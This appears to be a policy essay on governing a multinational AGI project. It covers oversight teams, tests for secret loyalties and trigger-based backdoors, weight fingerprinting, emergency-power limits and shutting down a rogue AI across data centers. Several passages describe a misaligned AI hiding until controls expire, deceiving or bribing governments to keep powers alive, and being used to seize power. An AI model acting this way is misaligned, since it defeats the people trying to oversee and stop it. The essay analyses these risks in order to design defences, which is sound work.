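Hastings-Woodhouse proposes two teams to oversee the project. One would check whether staff followed the safety rules and whether the rules worked. The other would estimate the chance of a catastrophe at each checkpoint. She separates this second team from the people who manage the risks, because anyone who wants the project to go ahead has a reason to understate the danger. In a joint project, the two teams should also answer to different groups of founders, so that no single government could control both.

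Employees who disagreed with a safety decision could take their case to a panel of three experts from outside their chain of command. Someone else could speak for them to keep them anonymous, and they could appeal if they lost. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes strengthening the laws that protect American whistleblowers, but a joint project would also employ people in eight other countries. The treaty itself would need to protect those employees, including when they reported misconduct by their host government.

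Urgent warnings should reach every founding member at the same time. Since 1959 the United States has used a system called CRITIC to send emergency intelligence to the president and other top officials. In its first year, it cut delivery time to the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. If the project's warnings went to Washington first, American officials could decide what the other members learned.

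Hastings-Woodhouse also wants a plan for responding to a coup by people inside the project, which might involve an emergency shutdown or military force. The soldiers nearest to half of a joint project's computers would be American. They would be useful against a rogue director but not against one with the president's support, so the other founders' plans would have to rely on their switches.

These controls would slow the project down. If AI made research 30 times faster, people might need to spend at least 30 times as many hours reviewing it, so she would limit the speed-up. She also thinks nobody can yet write a watertight argument that a much more capable model is safe, so a project that followed her rules would probably have to pause. A member that wanted to keep going would then have a reason to leave or take over.

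### Testing for hidden loyalties

The limits MacAskill's draft treaty sets on the AI's rules should prevent the AI from being loyal to any single country or person. But a director could publish acceptable rules and still give the AI a hidden loyalty, so the members would need to test whether the model they received was the one they had approved.

Testers could start checking the AI for secret loyalties by giving it the same order many times, changing only who it came from, such as the American president, the Japanese prime minister or the project's director. If it agreed to hide evidence from auditors only for the director, they would have found a problem. The tests should include orders that would actually help someone seize power, because a secretly loyal AI would probably behave normally on routine tasks such as booking a flight.

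These tests are poor at detecting a loyalty that appears only in response to a secret signal. If one in a million test prompts contains the signal, testers who run 10,000 prompts have about a 1% chance of including it. The auditing experiment by Marks and colleagues suggests that searching the training data works better than questioning the model.

Auditors chosen by different founders should see the training data, the code and a record of everyone who changed either. They could also repeat the last stages of training from an earlier copy of the model and compare the two results. If the second model behaved differently when a leader asked for help against his rivals, somebody might have altered the first one. Repeating the training would be expensive, and it would miss a loyalty that was already in the earlier copy.

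Finally, each founder should check that the project is running the model its auditors tested. A computer can calculate a short fingerprint from the model's weights, and the fingerprint changes if anyone alters a single number. An officer at each data center could compare it every day with the fingerprint of the tested model. The project must not control the computer that calculates the fingerprint, or it could report the expected result while running a different model.

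### One country, one vote

Many writers would prefer to model a joint project on CERN, the European physics laboratory, where each member state has one vote on the governing council. With nine equal founders, any five could outvote the United States. This would prevent one member from holding two thirds of the votes, as one may in MacAskill's draft. But the United States would have 11% of the votes, and if it still supplied 78% of the founders' investment, it would probably rather build AGI alone.

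Bostrom writes that a CERN-style project might be fairer and more acceptable to the great powers, but slower than a company and harder to protect from spies. Unlike CERN, where physicists can publish what they learn, an AGI project would have to keep its methods secret with staff from many countries, some of whom might have diplomatic protection. He also notes that governments and companies would continue their own competing projects unless they had also agreed to stop. The same is true of an Intelsat-style project.

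Even if members had equal votes, the country hosting the computers could seize them, and a host with a strong army would be hard to stop. CERN's members have never had to worry about Switzerland or France seizing its machines, because nobody could use a particle accelerator to defeat the others. A CERN-style AI project would need the same switches and split keys as MacAskill's.

### A company that anyone can own

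Bostrom's own model, Open Global Investment, is much closer to what already exists. One or more companies would develop AGI, and people and governments worldwide could buy shares in them. The host government, probably the United States, would regulate the companies but promise not to seize them. Foreign governments would have a say as shareholders, and rivals that owned part of a company might be less desperate to race against it.

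Bostrom argues that this would spread ownership more widely than an American government project. The Gini coefficient measures inequality from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to 1, when one person has everything. He estimates that it is about 0.90 to 0.92 for the world's stock ownership. For a project owned equally by all Americans and nobody else, it would be 0.96. The difference is modest, and tying votes to shares favors the rich in every country.

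Control may be less widely spread than ownership. Bostrom imagines three classes of shares with 1, 10 and 1,000 votes per share, and says that all three should ideally have many owners. Suppose a company issues a million shares of the first class, 100,000 of the second and 2,000 of the third. The third class then has half the votes but less than 0.2% of the shares. If the company's original owners kept those 2,000 shares, investors in 100 countries couldn't outvote them. Bostrom would limit how much any one country could own, perhaps to 20%, but the limit would have to apply to votes as well as shares.

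The model's main protection is property law. Bostrom points out that in American courts, a new act of Congress can override an older treaty, so members of an Intelsat-style project might have no legal remedy there. But foreign shareholders of an American company could sue under the Constitution, which requires the government to pay for property it takes. Influential Americans would also own shares and would have their own reasons to oppose a seizure.

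But the Constitution only requires the government to compensate owners when it takes their property. If the government seized the company, a court might award shareholders a fair price years later, while the government kept the AI. That would satisfy someone who had invested only for profit, but it wouldn't help a country that had bought shares to make sure nobody used AGI against it. Bostrom recognizes that legal protection may not be enough, so he also suggests placing data centers abroad and giving foreign countries keys.

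One advantage of the model over a single government project is that the company and the host government can restrain each other. Regulators could block a dangerous product, and executives could refuse an illegal order or go to court. If several companies were developing AGI, a government would also have to take over more than one. These checks would mostly disappear if the company and the government worked together. Bostrom himself expects that very fast progress might require an unusually close relationship between them.

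A reader who had turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic objected in the paper's comments that the model would reward the founders and early investors of AI companies, who he thinks have made the world more dangerous. Someone replied by suggesting that governments could tax extreme gains more heavily. Such a tax would reduce the owners' wealth without reducing their voting power.

The table compares who could take control under each design and who could stop the project if someone tried.

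| Design | Who could take control | Who could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| MacAskill's plan with all its safeguards | The United States, if it copied the weights before a shutdown; the project's director | Founders, with their switches; any four of them, by keeping stored weights locked |
| MacAskill's draft treaty alone | The United States, perhaps simply by voting | The other members, but only if they have more than a third of the votes |
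| CERN-style project | The host country; the project's director | A majority of members, if the host obeys the vote |
| Open Global Investment | The main shareholders and executives; the host government | The host government; courts; foreign governments, if they hold keys |

In every design, the country that hosts the computers is the member best placed to take over. Dividing them more evenly would protect the others whatever the voting rules were. If no member hosted more than a third, a government that seized its own data centers would face partners with at least twice as much computing power. MacAskill puts half of the computers in the United States because electricity is cheaper there than in most of the other founding countries, and because he thinks it makes the United States more likely to join.

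## Can emergency powers be made to end?

Emergency arrangements are usually meant to be temporary, like the interim rules in MacAskill's treaty. They protect the members only if the powers end, and governments have long tried to ensure that they do.

### The Roman dictatorship

For about three centuries, the Roman Republic gave one man special authority in a crisis and got it back afterward. When Rome faced a problem that its ordinary officials couldn't handle, one of the two consuls who headed the government named a dictator, usually on the Senate's advice. The dictator outranked every other official while he dealt with the problem, and then he resigned. His task might be to stop an invasion, or only to hold an election while both consuls were away at war.

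The ancient historian Appian, in *Civil Wars*, says that Roman dictators served for only six months. Mark Wilson, who published a history of the office in 2021, doubts that this was a general rule. According to *Dictator* (2022), a review of his book, some dictators served longer, and most resigned because they had finished their task. Among 66 known cases, only one dictator tried to stay beyond his mandate. The surviving accounts date from long after the early dictators, so this record may be too flattering.

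*Mark B. Wilson, Dictator* (Díaz Fernández, 2023) explains that Wilson thinks the office depended more on custom and trust than on law. But a dictator would also have found it difficult to stay in office, because he needed the Senate's approval to spend public money and probably couldn't count on an army loyal to him personally. In 363 BC, Lucius Manlius became dictator to hammer a nail into a temple wall, a ritual against plague, but he began raising troops for a war instead. Other officials forced him to resign, and he faced prosecution the next year.

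Machiavelli, in his *Discourses on Livy*, compares Rome's dictators with a commission of ten men appointed in 451 BC to write the city's laws. A dictator governed alongside the consuls, the Senate and the tribunes (who represented the common people), and couldn't abolish their offices. The Ten governed without consuls or tribunes. According to Roman tradition, they refused to leave office when their term ended, and gave up power only after the army and much of the population walked out of the city. Machiavelli concludes that unrestricted authority is always dangerous if it lasts a year or more.

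### Sulla and Caesar

After 202 BC, Rome stopped appointing dictators to fight its wars. It extended the commands of its generals instead, a practice that Machiavelli blames for ruining the Republic. A general who led the same soldiers for years could win their loyalty away from the Senate.

Lucius Cornelius Sulla was such a general. He won a civil war in 82 BC, when both consuls were dead. According to Appian, Sulla told the Senate to choose a temporary official, who then asked the people to make Sulla dictator. His term would last until he had put Rome, Italy and the government on a firm foundation, and only he could decide when he had done so. Appian calls the vote a "pretence of an election" and says it made the dictatorship unlimited for the first time.

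Sulla did resign about three years later, although nobody could have made him. Julius Caesar did not give up power. His first dictatorship lasted 11 days in 49 BC, and his second lasted about a year. He received a ten-year term in 46 BC and became dictator for an unlimited time early in 44 BC, weeks before a group of senators murdered him. The old customs had formally changed little, but Sulla and Caesar each had an army that would fight for him against the rest of the government.

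### A larger majority each time

Each term Caesar received was longer than the last. In *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), written with terrorist attacks in mind, the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman instead proposed short terms that become harder to renew. A president could use emergency powers without the legislature's approval for a week or two, until it could vote. A simple majority could then extend the powers for two or three months. The next two months would require 60% of the votes, the two after that 70%, and every later extension 80%.

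Ackerman calls this the "supermajoritarian escalator". After about half a year, just over a fifth of the legislature could end the emergency by refusing to renew it. He would also give opposition parties most of the seats on the committees that oversee the emergency, so that legislators would not have to rely on the government's account when they vote.

Under American law, a national emergency can be easier to continue than to end. The president can renew it every year by giving notice. Congress can pass a resolution to end it, but the president can veto the resolution, so opponents may need a two-thirds majority in both houses to override the veto. The emergency that President Carter declared over Iran in 1979 was still in force more than 45 years later.

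Suppose an AI defense command has 20 members and needs 16 votes to continue. If the danger has passed and each member has a 50% chance of voting to renew anyway, the command ends 99.4% of the time. Under simple majority rule, it would end only 59% of the time. But if the danger is real and each member has a 90% chance of recognizing it, each vote has about a 4% chance of ending the command by mistake. With six votes a year, the chance of ending it by mistake within the year is 23%.

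A misaligned AI could also exploit the rule, because it would have to deceive or bribe only five of the 20 governments. A commander could let one emergency lapse and declare another, which would reset the requirement to a simple majority. The members could prevent this by counting all emergencies within, for example, two years as one.

### Do governments obey emergency rules?

About nine in ten national constitutions contain emergency provisions. These usually specify who can declare an emergency and how, but give much less detail on how it should end. A law blog at Temple University calls this an "exit problem".

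*Unconstitutional States of Emergency* (Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali, 2022) examined 853 emergency declarations and classified 115 of them, about 13%, as unlawful. Autocratic governments broke their constitutions more often than democratic ones. Unlawful emergencies were also more likely after political turmoil than after natural disasters. In political turmoil, a government has opponents to suppress, and the same might be true in a dispute over whether an AI is dangerous.

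Part of this pattern reversed during the pandemic. Bjørnskov and Voigt (2026) report in *Covid and the Constitution* that unlawful emergencies were substantially more likely in democracies. They were also more likely in countries with better rule of law and in those whose constitutions gave governments more freedom in an emergency. So having democracies as members would not guarantee that an AI authority kept to its rules.

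Stricter rules don't always help either. Emergencies were more likely to be unconstitutional where a second chamber of parliament had to approve them. A government may be more tempted to ignore the rules if they add another veto. If so, an 80% requirement would carry the same danger. Stricter rules may also be easier to break, since a government with almost unlimited legal powers can abuse those powers without breaking any law.

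However, Bjørnskov and Voigt (2018), in *Why Do Governments Call a State of Emergency?*, found that constitutional rules affect when governments declare emergencies, and that even military coup governments seem to be subject to them.

More emergency power may not bring better protection. In a comparison of up to 122 countries from 1990 to 2011, natural disasters killed more people where the constitution gave the executive greater emergency powers, even after accounting for how many people each disaster affected. This is a correlation, and an AI might adapt to the response in a way that an earthquake can't. Still, advocates of a powerful AI authority shouldn't assume that its powers would make it effective.

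### Why a promise to leave is not enough

Governments that break emergency rules usually face courts, voters and armies. An AI authority might become too powerful for any of these to restrain, and its promise to return power would then be hard to enforce. Economists call this a commitment problem, in which people would like to bind themselves now but know they will be able to break the promise later.

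Suppose a director values staying in office illegally at 6 if he succeeds and at −20 if the members remove him. When the members have a 50% chance of removing him, he can expect to lose 7 by trying, so he leaves on time. If better AI reduces their chance to 10%, he can expect to gain 3.4. He breaks even when their chance is about 23%. A director who sincerely promised to leave may therefore break his promise once the members become less able to remove him.

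Some people keep such promises anyway, as Sulla did. But the members would have to choose a director who would do the same, and they couldn't correct a wrong choice.

### When allies are safe from one another

The members of a defense authority might also turn on one another after defeating the AI. *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* (Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, 2006) models this problem, assuming that nobody can make a binding promise. Each member has a fixed amount of power. A group with more than half of the total can eliminate everyone else for good, and those who remain divide the prize in proportion to their power. They can then turn on each other in the same way.

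In a group of two, the stronger member can eliminate the weaker unless they are exactly equal. Three members with powers of 3, 4 and 5 are all safe. None of them has more than half of the total power of 12, so it takes two to eliminate the third. The members with 4 and 5 could eliminate the one with 3, but the member with 5 would then eliminate the one with 4, so the member with 4 refuses to take part. The weaker member of every other pair refuses for the same reason.

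If a fourth member with a power of 10 joins, the first three have 12 of the 22 units, so they can eliminate him, and they know they will be safe from one another afterward. He can't save himself by offering two of them an alliance against the third, because he is stronger than any two of them together. The strongest member therefore gets nothing, and the weakest member's share of the prize rises from 14% to 25%.

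If a fifth member with a power of 20 joins these four, all five are safe. The new member can't rule alone, because he has less than half of the total power of 42. The other four have 22 between them and could eliminate him, but the member with 10 refuses, because the three weakest would eliminate him next. However, if any one of the four disappears, the other three have at most 19 between them, and the member with 20 can rule alone.

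Acemoglu and colleagues use these numbers to interpret the Politburo, the Soviet Union's highest ruling body. If the member with 20 dies, the three weakest eliminate the one with 10. After Stalin died in March 1953, his security chief Lavrenti Beria became the most powerful man in the country, but his colleagues overthrew him within four months and later had him executed. Numbers are easy to fit to a purge after it has happened, so the case illustrates the model but doesn't test it.

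Making it harder to overpower others can even leave a weak member less safe. Suppose defenders have an advantage, so a group needs more than 60% of the total power to eliminate the rest. If three members have 3, 4 and 5 units of power, the two strongest together have 75%, enough to eliminate the weakest. The strongest would then have only 56% of the remaining power, too little to eliminate his partner. Since neither of the two strongest has to fear the other afterward, they have no reason to spare the third.

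The model also gives a reason why a strong member might want less power. *Coalition Formation in Political Games*, an earlier version of Acemoglu and colleagues' paper, mentions that people may give up their guns to become acceptable partners. If the member with 10 in the four-member example cut his power to 4.5, the members with 3 and 4 would prefer him as a partner to the member with 5, because he would take a smaller share. A country that hosts a defense authority could similarly give up some of its chips, although the other members would have to verify that it wasn't hiding more.

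Real states don't always betray their allies when they would gain from it, and some have nuclear weapons that would make eliminating them very dangerous. Members should still use the model to test any proposed alliance, by asking who could overpower whom after the AI's defeat and whether those who could do it would then be safe from each other.

### Limits the holder can't ignore

Some limits on an authority, such as an end date in a treaty or a promise to delete the model weights, work only if the authority agrees to obey them. Limits that depend on things the members keep, such as chips, money or their own experts, work even against a director who wants to stay.

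| Limit | If the authority refuses to leave |
|---|---|
| End date in a treaty | It breaks the law, but keeps its powers until somebody removes it |
| Promise to delete the weights | It keeps a copy, and the members may never know |
| Budget that members renew | It can continue until its savings run out |
| Chips that need new codes from members | The chips stop when the last codes expire, unless its engineers get around the lock |
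| Members' own chips, models and experts | They can defend themselves without it, and perhaps resist it |

The members could combine the escalator with chips that need codes. In a command with 20 members, the chips might need codes from 11 members for the first two months, then from 12, 14 and finally 16. The commander would then have to defeat a physical limit instead of just ignoring a voting rule.

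These limits weaken if members stop maintaining the capabilities they kept, as most of Athens's allies stopped maintaining their navies. Members should therefore practice running the defense without the central authority, perhaps for one day every few months. The drill would also show whether the authority's chips stop running when the codes stop.

### Ending before the lead becomes decisive

Even strong safeguards have to take effect while the other members can still defeat the host in a conflict. Suppose five members with powers of 3, 4, 5, 10 and 20 form a defense authority, and the strongest hosts it. Access to the authority's AI makes the host 4% stronger each month, while the others' power stays the same. After two months the host has a power of 21.6, still less than the others' combined 22. After three months it has 22.5 and can overpower all of them together, so a six-month term would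 expire three months too late for them to enforce its end.

The members should therefore base the length of the term on how fast the host might gain strength, not only on how long the emergency might last. They could also make the powers expire early if the host's share of the members' combined computing power passed an agreed limit. But better software could give the host a decisive lead without any new chips, and the host might hide what its models can do. Short terms are safer because they depend less on measuring the lead correctly.

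### An AI that waits

A short term has the opposite danger, because a misaligned AI could hide until the powers expired. When President Obama announced in 2009 that he would send more troops to Afghanistan and begin withdrawing them in July 2011, critics such as Senator John McCain similarly argued that the Taliban would wait for the withdrawal.

Suppose a hidden AI has a 20% chance of success if it attacks while the command exists and a 60% chance after the command ends, and that investigators have a 10% chance of finding the AI each month. If the command lasts six months, the AI has a 53% chance of staying hidden until the command ends, so waiting gives it a 32% chance of success overall, which is better than attacking at once. If the command lasts a year, waiting gives it only a 17% chance, so it does better to attack at once, when people are ready.

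Like a longer term, better detection or a faster restart could remove the advantage of waiting. If investigators had a 20% chance of finding the AI each month, waiting six months would give it about a 16% chance of success. Alternatively, the result would be almost the same if the members could restart the command quickly enough to cut the AI's chance after the end date from 60% to 30%.

The members could therefore keep searching for hidden AI systems permanently while letting the power to shut down other people's computers expire. Restoring that power should take only a simple majority, and staff should regularly practice restoring it. An escalator would also make the end date harder for an AI to predict, because a large enough majority could always extend the term.

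Replacing the date with a condition, such as "until the danger has passed", would give the AI no date to wait for. But Sulla's term had such a condition, and he himself judged whether he had met it. A commander who wanted to stay could always claim that one more copy of the AI might be hiding. If the members use a condition, they need their own experts to decide when the authority has met it, and a final date in case those experts are wrong or are afraid to declare it met.

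## How much of the benefit could a federation keep?

Members can take back emergency powers more easily if they grant only a few, but an authority with few powers might fail to stop a misaligned AI. To see how much protection members would give up, we can compare how three designs would handle the same emergency.

Suppose a misaligned AI has copied itself to 12 data centers, two in each of six countries. Two of the countries are rival great powers. The government of one of the four smaller countries doubts that the AI is dangerous. Some of the data centers also run software for hospitals and banks.

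The first design is a world authority with staff in every large data center and the power to disconnect any of these centers. The second is a federation whose members share a warning system and have agreed in advance what a common commander may do for a limited time. The third is a set of separate countries linked only by hotlines.

Researchers call such an emergency a loss of control. In September 2026, a UN scientific panel defined this as people being unable to reliably direct, restrain or stop an AI system that acts on its own (Hindustan Times, *‘Significant loss of control’*). This scenario is one of the easier cases. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) argues that shutting down an AI is relatively straightforward if it runs only in data centers, and much harder if it has spread to personal computers.

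### What a shutdown would take

In *Infinite Potential*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) describe an exercise at the research organization RAND about how the US government might respond to a rogue AI. They ran it four times with 50 players in total, about a third of them current or former officials and the rest analysts. The players acted as the president's senior security advisers. They heard about a cyberattack that had killed 26 people in Los Angeles and disrupted systems around the world. A week later in the story, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible and still spreading.

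Before that, the players most wanted to know who had attacked, because the best responses to different attackers were incompatible. They wanted to mobilize forces near Taiwan if it was China, but they needed China's help to lock down networks if it was a rogue AI. Some steps made sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating data centers that the attacker might have compromised. Players in every run doubted that the government could shut down networked machines on a wide scale, and wanted a back channel to China.

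The exercise shows what 50 people on the American side asked for, which may not be what would work. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) gives a separate reason to plan with other countries. Vermeer examined three drastic measures that the United States might take alone, including a worldwide internet shutdown, and concluded that none was likely to be reliable and that acting alone at short notice would be risky.

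Disconnecting the data centers is also only the first step. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) divides the response into containment, which stops the AI from operating freely; neutralization, which removes it; and recovery. If people lift containment before they have removed the AI, it can operate freely again.

He also sorts incidents into three classes. In the mildest, people can contain the AI without disrupting more than one data center. In the second, which includes our scenario, they need to impose wider limits on computing or networks. In the most severe, they would have to shut down infrastructure such as the power grid, which could itself cause a catastrophe.

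### The world authority

The authority's inspectors can see the activity logs of all 12 data centers, so they might recognize the pattern within an hour. The director then orders a shutdown, and the authority's staff carry it out. The two great powers don't have to trust each other, because both get the same order from a body that belongs to neither.

The response could still stall if the director doubted the evidence, since nobody else could act. A switch might also fail. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists as an open question whether there would be several independent ways to shut off a data center. If two methods each work 90% of the time and fail independently, at least one works 99% of the time.

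The small country that doubts the danger can't do much, because the authority's staff are already inside its data centers. But a great power could send soldiers to remove the staff. The authority would then have to leave two data centers running or be strong enough to defeat a great power, and an authority that strong could rule everyone else too.

During recovery, the authority decides when each data center may restart, so no country can reconnect too early. But if a hospital's software stays offline longer than necessary, the hospital has nobody else to ask for an earlier restart.

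The authority could also abuse these powers by disconnecting a country's banks during an argument over its budget, or a newspaper's servers before an election. In two of the RAND runs, players raised concerns about civil rights when they discussed building shutdown switches into many networked products, even though the switches would have belonged to their own government, which they could vote out.

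### The federation

The federation uses the warning system from the earlier example, in which any two of five centers can raise an alert. The system catches about 99% of real threats, but the centers need information from AI companies. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) point out in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* that detection currently depends on developers' own testing and monitoring, and that no clear thresholds exist for when an incident should trigger an emergency response.

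*The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance* raises the question of who would decide that an AI incident had become an international emergency. The federation's members could settle this in advance. For example, an alert from two centers could give the commander operational control of national shutdown teams, but only to isolate data centers on an agreed list for up to 72 hours. RAND's players were willing to isolate suspect data centers before they knew who had attacked, so governments might be willing to approve this step beforehand. Governments should keep control of decisions about retaliation, which depend on who was responsible, and about whether to shut down a power grid.

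The great powers are the most likely to cause delay, because each might fear that the other would stay connected and use the time to attack. The commander could have both disconnect at the same minute, with observers from the smaller countries present at all four data centers.

The small country that doubts the danger could refuse the commander's order. Under the six-hour rule suggested earlier, the other five could then cut its connections to their networks. Its two data centers would keep running, but the AI there would be largely isolated. Cutting off a great power would be much harder, because it does more business with the other five and might treat the cutoff as an attack.

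Recovery could be the federation's weakest point, because each country decides when to reconnect. Suppose staying offline costs a country $50 million a day, and reconnecting three days early carries a 5% chance of restarting the emergency, which would cost each of the six countries $2 billion. Reconnecting early saves the country $150 million and costs it $100 million on average, for a net gain of $50 million. The other five together lose $500 million on average. They would do better to pay the country $60 million to wait, and a common fund could make such payments without bargaining during the crisis.

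The 72-hour limit may also be too short. When an AI is actively resisting people, Gruetzemacher wants containment to last until they have verified that the threat is gone. The members could let the commander's powers expire on time but require each government to keep its own data centers offline until inspectors from two other members have checked them. The commander would then have no reason to ask for more time.

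A commander who wanted to abuse these powers could shut down only 12 data centers for three days, and would have to rely on borrowed teams who could see what they were disconnecting. It would be hard to rule anyone that way. But a three-day shutdown could help one great power if it attacked the other during those days, so each would probably keep its military computers off the list.

### Separate states with hotlines

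With only hotlines, each government sees only its own two data centers and may mistake the attack for an ordinary fault. Even a government that wanted to warn the others might know too little, because AI companies may not have told it about the attack and it may have limited means of finding out for itself. Lee and Hedlin point out in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that the main federal agency that tests AI in the United States has a budget of $15 million a year, compared with almost $90 million for its British counterpart. China's government has more power over its companies, but divides oversight among several agencies.

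Each of the six governments then makes its own decision. If the great powers notice the attack at about the same time, each may suspect the other, and the RAND exercise suggests that this could push them toward the wrong response. A hotline would help if officials on both sides already knew each other, so Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that Washington and Beijing need to talk regularly. In RAND's *Infinite Potential* games about a hostile foreign campaign, players concluded that even the United States and its allies still lacked ways to identify an attacker and respond together.

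Some countries might act quickly at home. According to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025), China classifies AI security incidents alongside natural disasters, and in September 2025 it issued a guide to emergencies involving generative AI services. American companies are also preparing. *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout* (Tom's Hardware) reports that OpenAI runs exercises on a range of scenarios. But plans that countries and companies make separately may not fit together, and some may never have been tried. The Future Society (2026) lists "Response capacity exists on paper only" among the findings from a 2025 meeting in Athens on serious AI incidents.

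If the small country refuses to act, the others have no agreed way to respond. They can argue with it, cut its connections one by one, or send their own forces. Gruetzemacher notes that stopping an AI established in many countries will require either coordination or violating other nations' sovereignty. Each country also decides for itself when to reconnect, and no common fund compensates it for waiting.

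This design gives nobody any new power over other countries. A government could still abuse its own emergency laws, or trick a rival into shutting down its data centers with a false warning. But if one government mistakes a harmless fault for a rogue AI, the other five can keep their computers running.

### Where the federation falls short

Suppose each country disconnects both of its data centers within a day 98% of the time under the world authority, 95% of the time in the federation, and 80% of the time with hotlines. If the countries succeed or fail independently, all six succeed 89% of the time under the authority, 74% in the federation, and 26% with hotlines. Compared with hotlines, the authority would raise the chance that all six succeed by about 62 percentage points and the federation would raise it by about 47, or about three quarters as much.

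Because shutdown fails if any one country fails, this result depends heavily on each country's reliability. If each country succeeded only 90% of the time, all six would succeed together 53% of the time, and the federation would provide 43% of the benefit. Regular drills could therefore matter as much as the choice of design.

The table extends the comparison to all five defense tasks, including the two that come before the emergency.

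| Task | World authority | Federation | Separate states with hotlines | Does the federation match the authority? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Its inspectors see all the logs | Five centers share data, and any two can raise an alert | Each country watches its own data centers | Yes, if companies share their data |
| Decide | The director decides | An agreed rule covers 72 hours of isolation; governments decide the rest | Six governments decide separately | Yes for temporary isolation; no for anything more |
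| Carry out | Its own staff | National teams under one commander | National agencies, at different times | No, if a member refuses or reconnects early |
| Build defensive AI | One central laboratory | A few jointly funded laboratories | Each country that can afford it | Yes, at a higher cost and with less risk from one laboratory's failure |
| Enforce rules | Its own inspectors, with binding powers | National inspectors, with joint penalties for countries | Each country's own laws | No, if a powerful member breaks the rules |

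The federation protects less well than the authority mainly when a member is unwilling to cooperate, because a federation can't force a great power to disconnect a data center or obey a limit on training. The authority can do so only if it is stronger than that great power. So most of the protection that a federation can't provide depends on the same power that would make the authority dangerous.

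### A break-even rule

Centralizing is worth the danger if it reduces the risk of AI takeover by more than it increases the risk of tyranny, with the increase weighted by how bad tyranny is relative to takeover. If tyranny is half as bad as takeover, for example, we multiply the increase by 0.5.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a world authority would cut the chance of AI takeover from 10% to 6% but raise the chance of tyranny from 2% to 8%. Centralizing would then remove four percentage points of takeover risk and add six of tyranny risk, so it would be worthwhile only if tyranny is less than two-thirds as bad as takeover.

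But this compares the authority only with separate states. If a federation provides three quarters of the benefit, it cuts the chance of takeover to 7%. Suppose it also raises the chance of tyranny to 3%. It then lowers the risk of takeover by three percentage points and raises the risk of tyranny by one, so it is better than separate states unless tyranny is at least three times as bad as takeover. Moving from the federation to the authority would lower the risk of takeover by only one more point and raise the risk of tyranny by another five, which is worthwhile only if tyranny is less than a fifth as bad as takeover.

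If the federation provided only a quarter of the benefit, the chance of takeover would fall to 9%. Replacing the federation with the authority would then be worthwhile if tyranny were less than three fifths as bad as takeover. Advocates of a world authority therefore need to show that it would work much better than a federation, not just better than hotlines.

### What we don't know

None of these figures comes from data. Experts disagree about the chance of an AI takeover, and we can't tell from RAND's exercise how much any design would reduce it. How much the authority would raise the risk of tyranny depends on its safeguards, such as chips that stop working when members withhold their codes.

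How bad a tyranny would be depends on what the rulers did and whether anyone could remove them. A tyranny that lasted 20 years would be terrible, but people could recover from it, while a permanent one might be nearly as bad as an AI takeover, or worse.

If we are unsure how bad tyranny would be, we can still use the rule by taking a probability-weighted average. If there is a 50% chance that tyranny is a fifth as bad as takeover and a 50% chance that it is equally bad, the average is 0.6, just under two thirds, so centralizing would be narrowly worthwhile in the original example. If the chance that they are equally bad were 60%, the average would be 0.68, and centralizing would not be worthwhile. When such a small change in a guess reverses the answer, members have a good reason to prefer an arrangement they can undo.

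### When the two risks are linked

A coup could lead to an AI takeover, because a director who used AI to seize power might lose control of it. *AI National Security Scenarios* lists tyranny and loss of control to a rogue superintelligence as separate dangers, and so far the rule has treated them as separate too. Suppose instead that a third of the cases of tyranny that the authority adds end in takeover. Two of the six points then move from tyranny to takeover, so the authority lowers the chance of takeover by two points, to 8%, and raises the chance of tyranny by four, to 6%. Centralizing is then better only if tyranny is less than half as bad as takeover.

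In a country that had to face a rogue AI alone, frightened citizens might also give their leader powers that he never returned. This would strengthen the case for the authority. If it raised the chance of tyranny among separate states from 2% to 4%, the authority would increase that chance by four percentage points instead of six. The authority would then be worth creating whenever tyranny was less bad than takeover.

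Some defenses could lower the risks of both AI takeover and tyranny. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* argues that if people could stop a superintelligence whenever it tried to do harm, they would also be safe from a government or company that used an obedient one to seize power. A defense that cut the chance of takeover from 10% to 8% without making tyranny more likely would be worth having no matter how bad tyranny is. But if only the authority had this defense, it wouldn't protect anyone else from the authority. To lower both risks, each member would need its own copy and the computers to run it. A federation could provide these.
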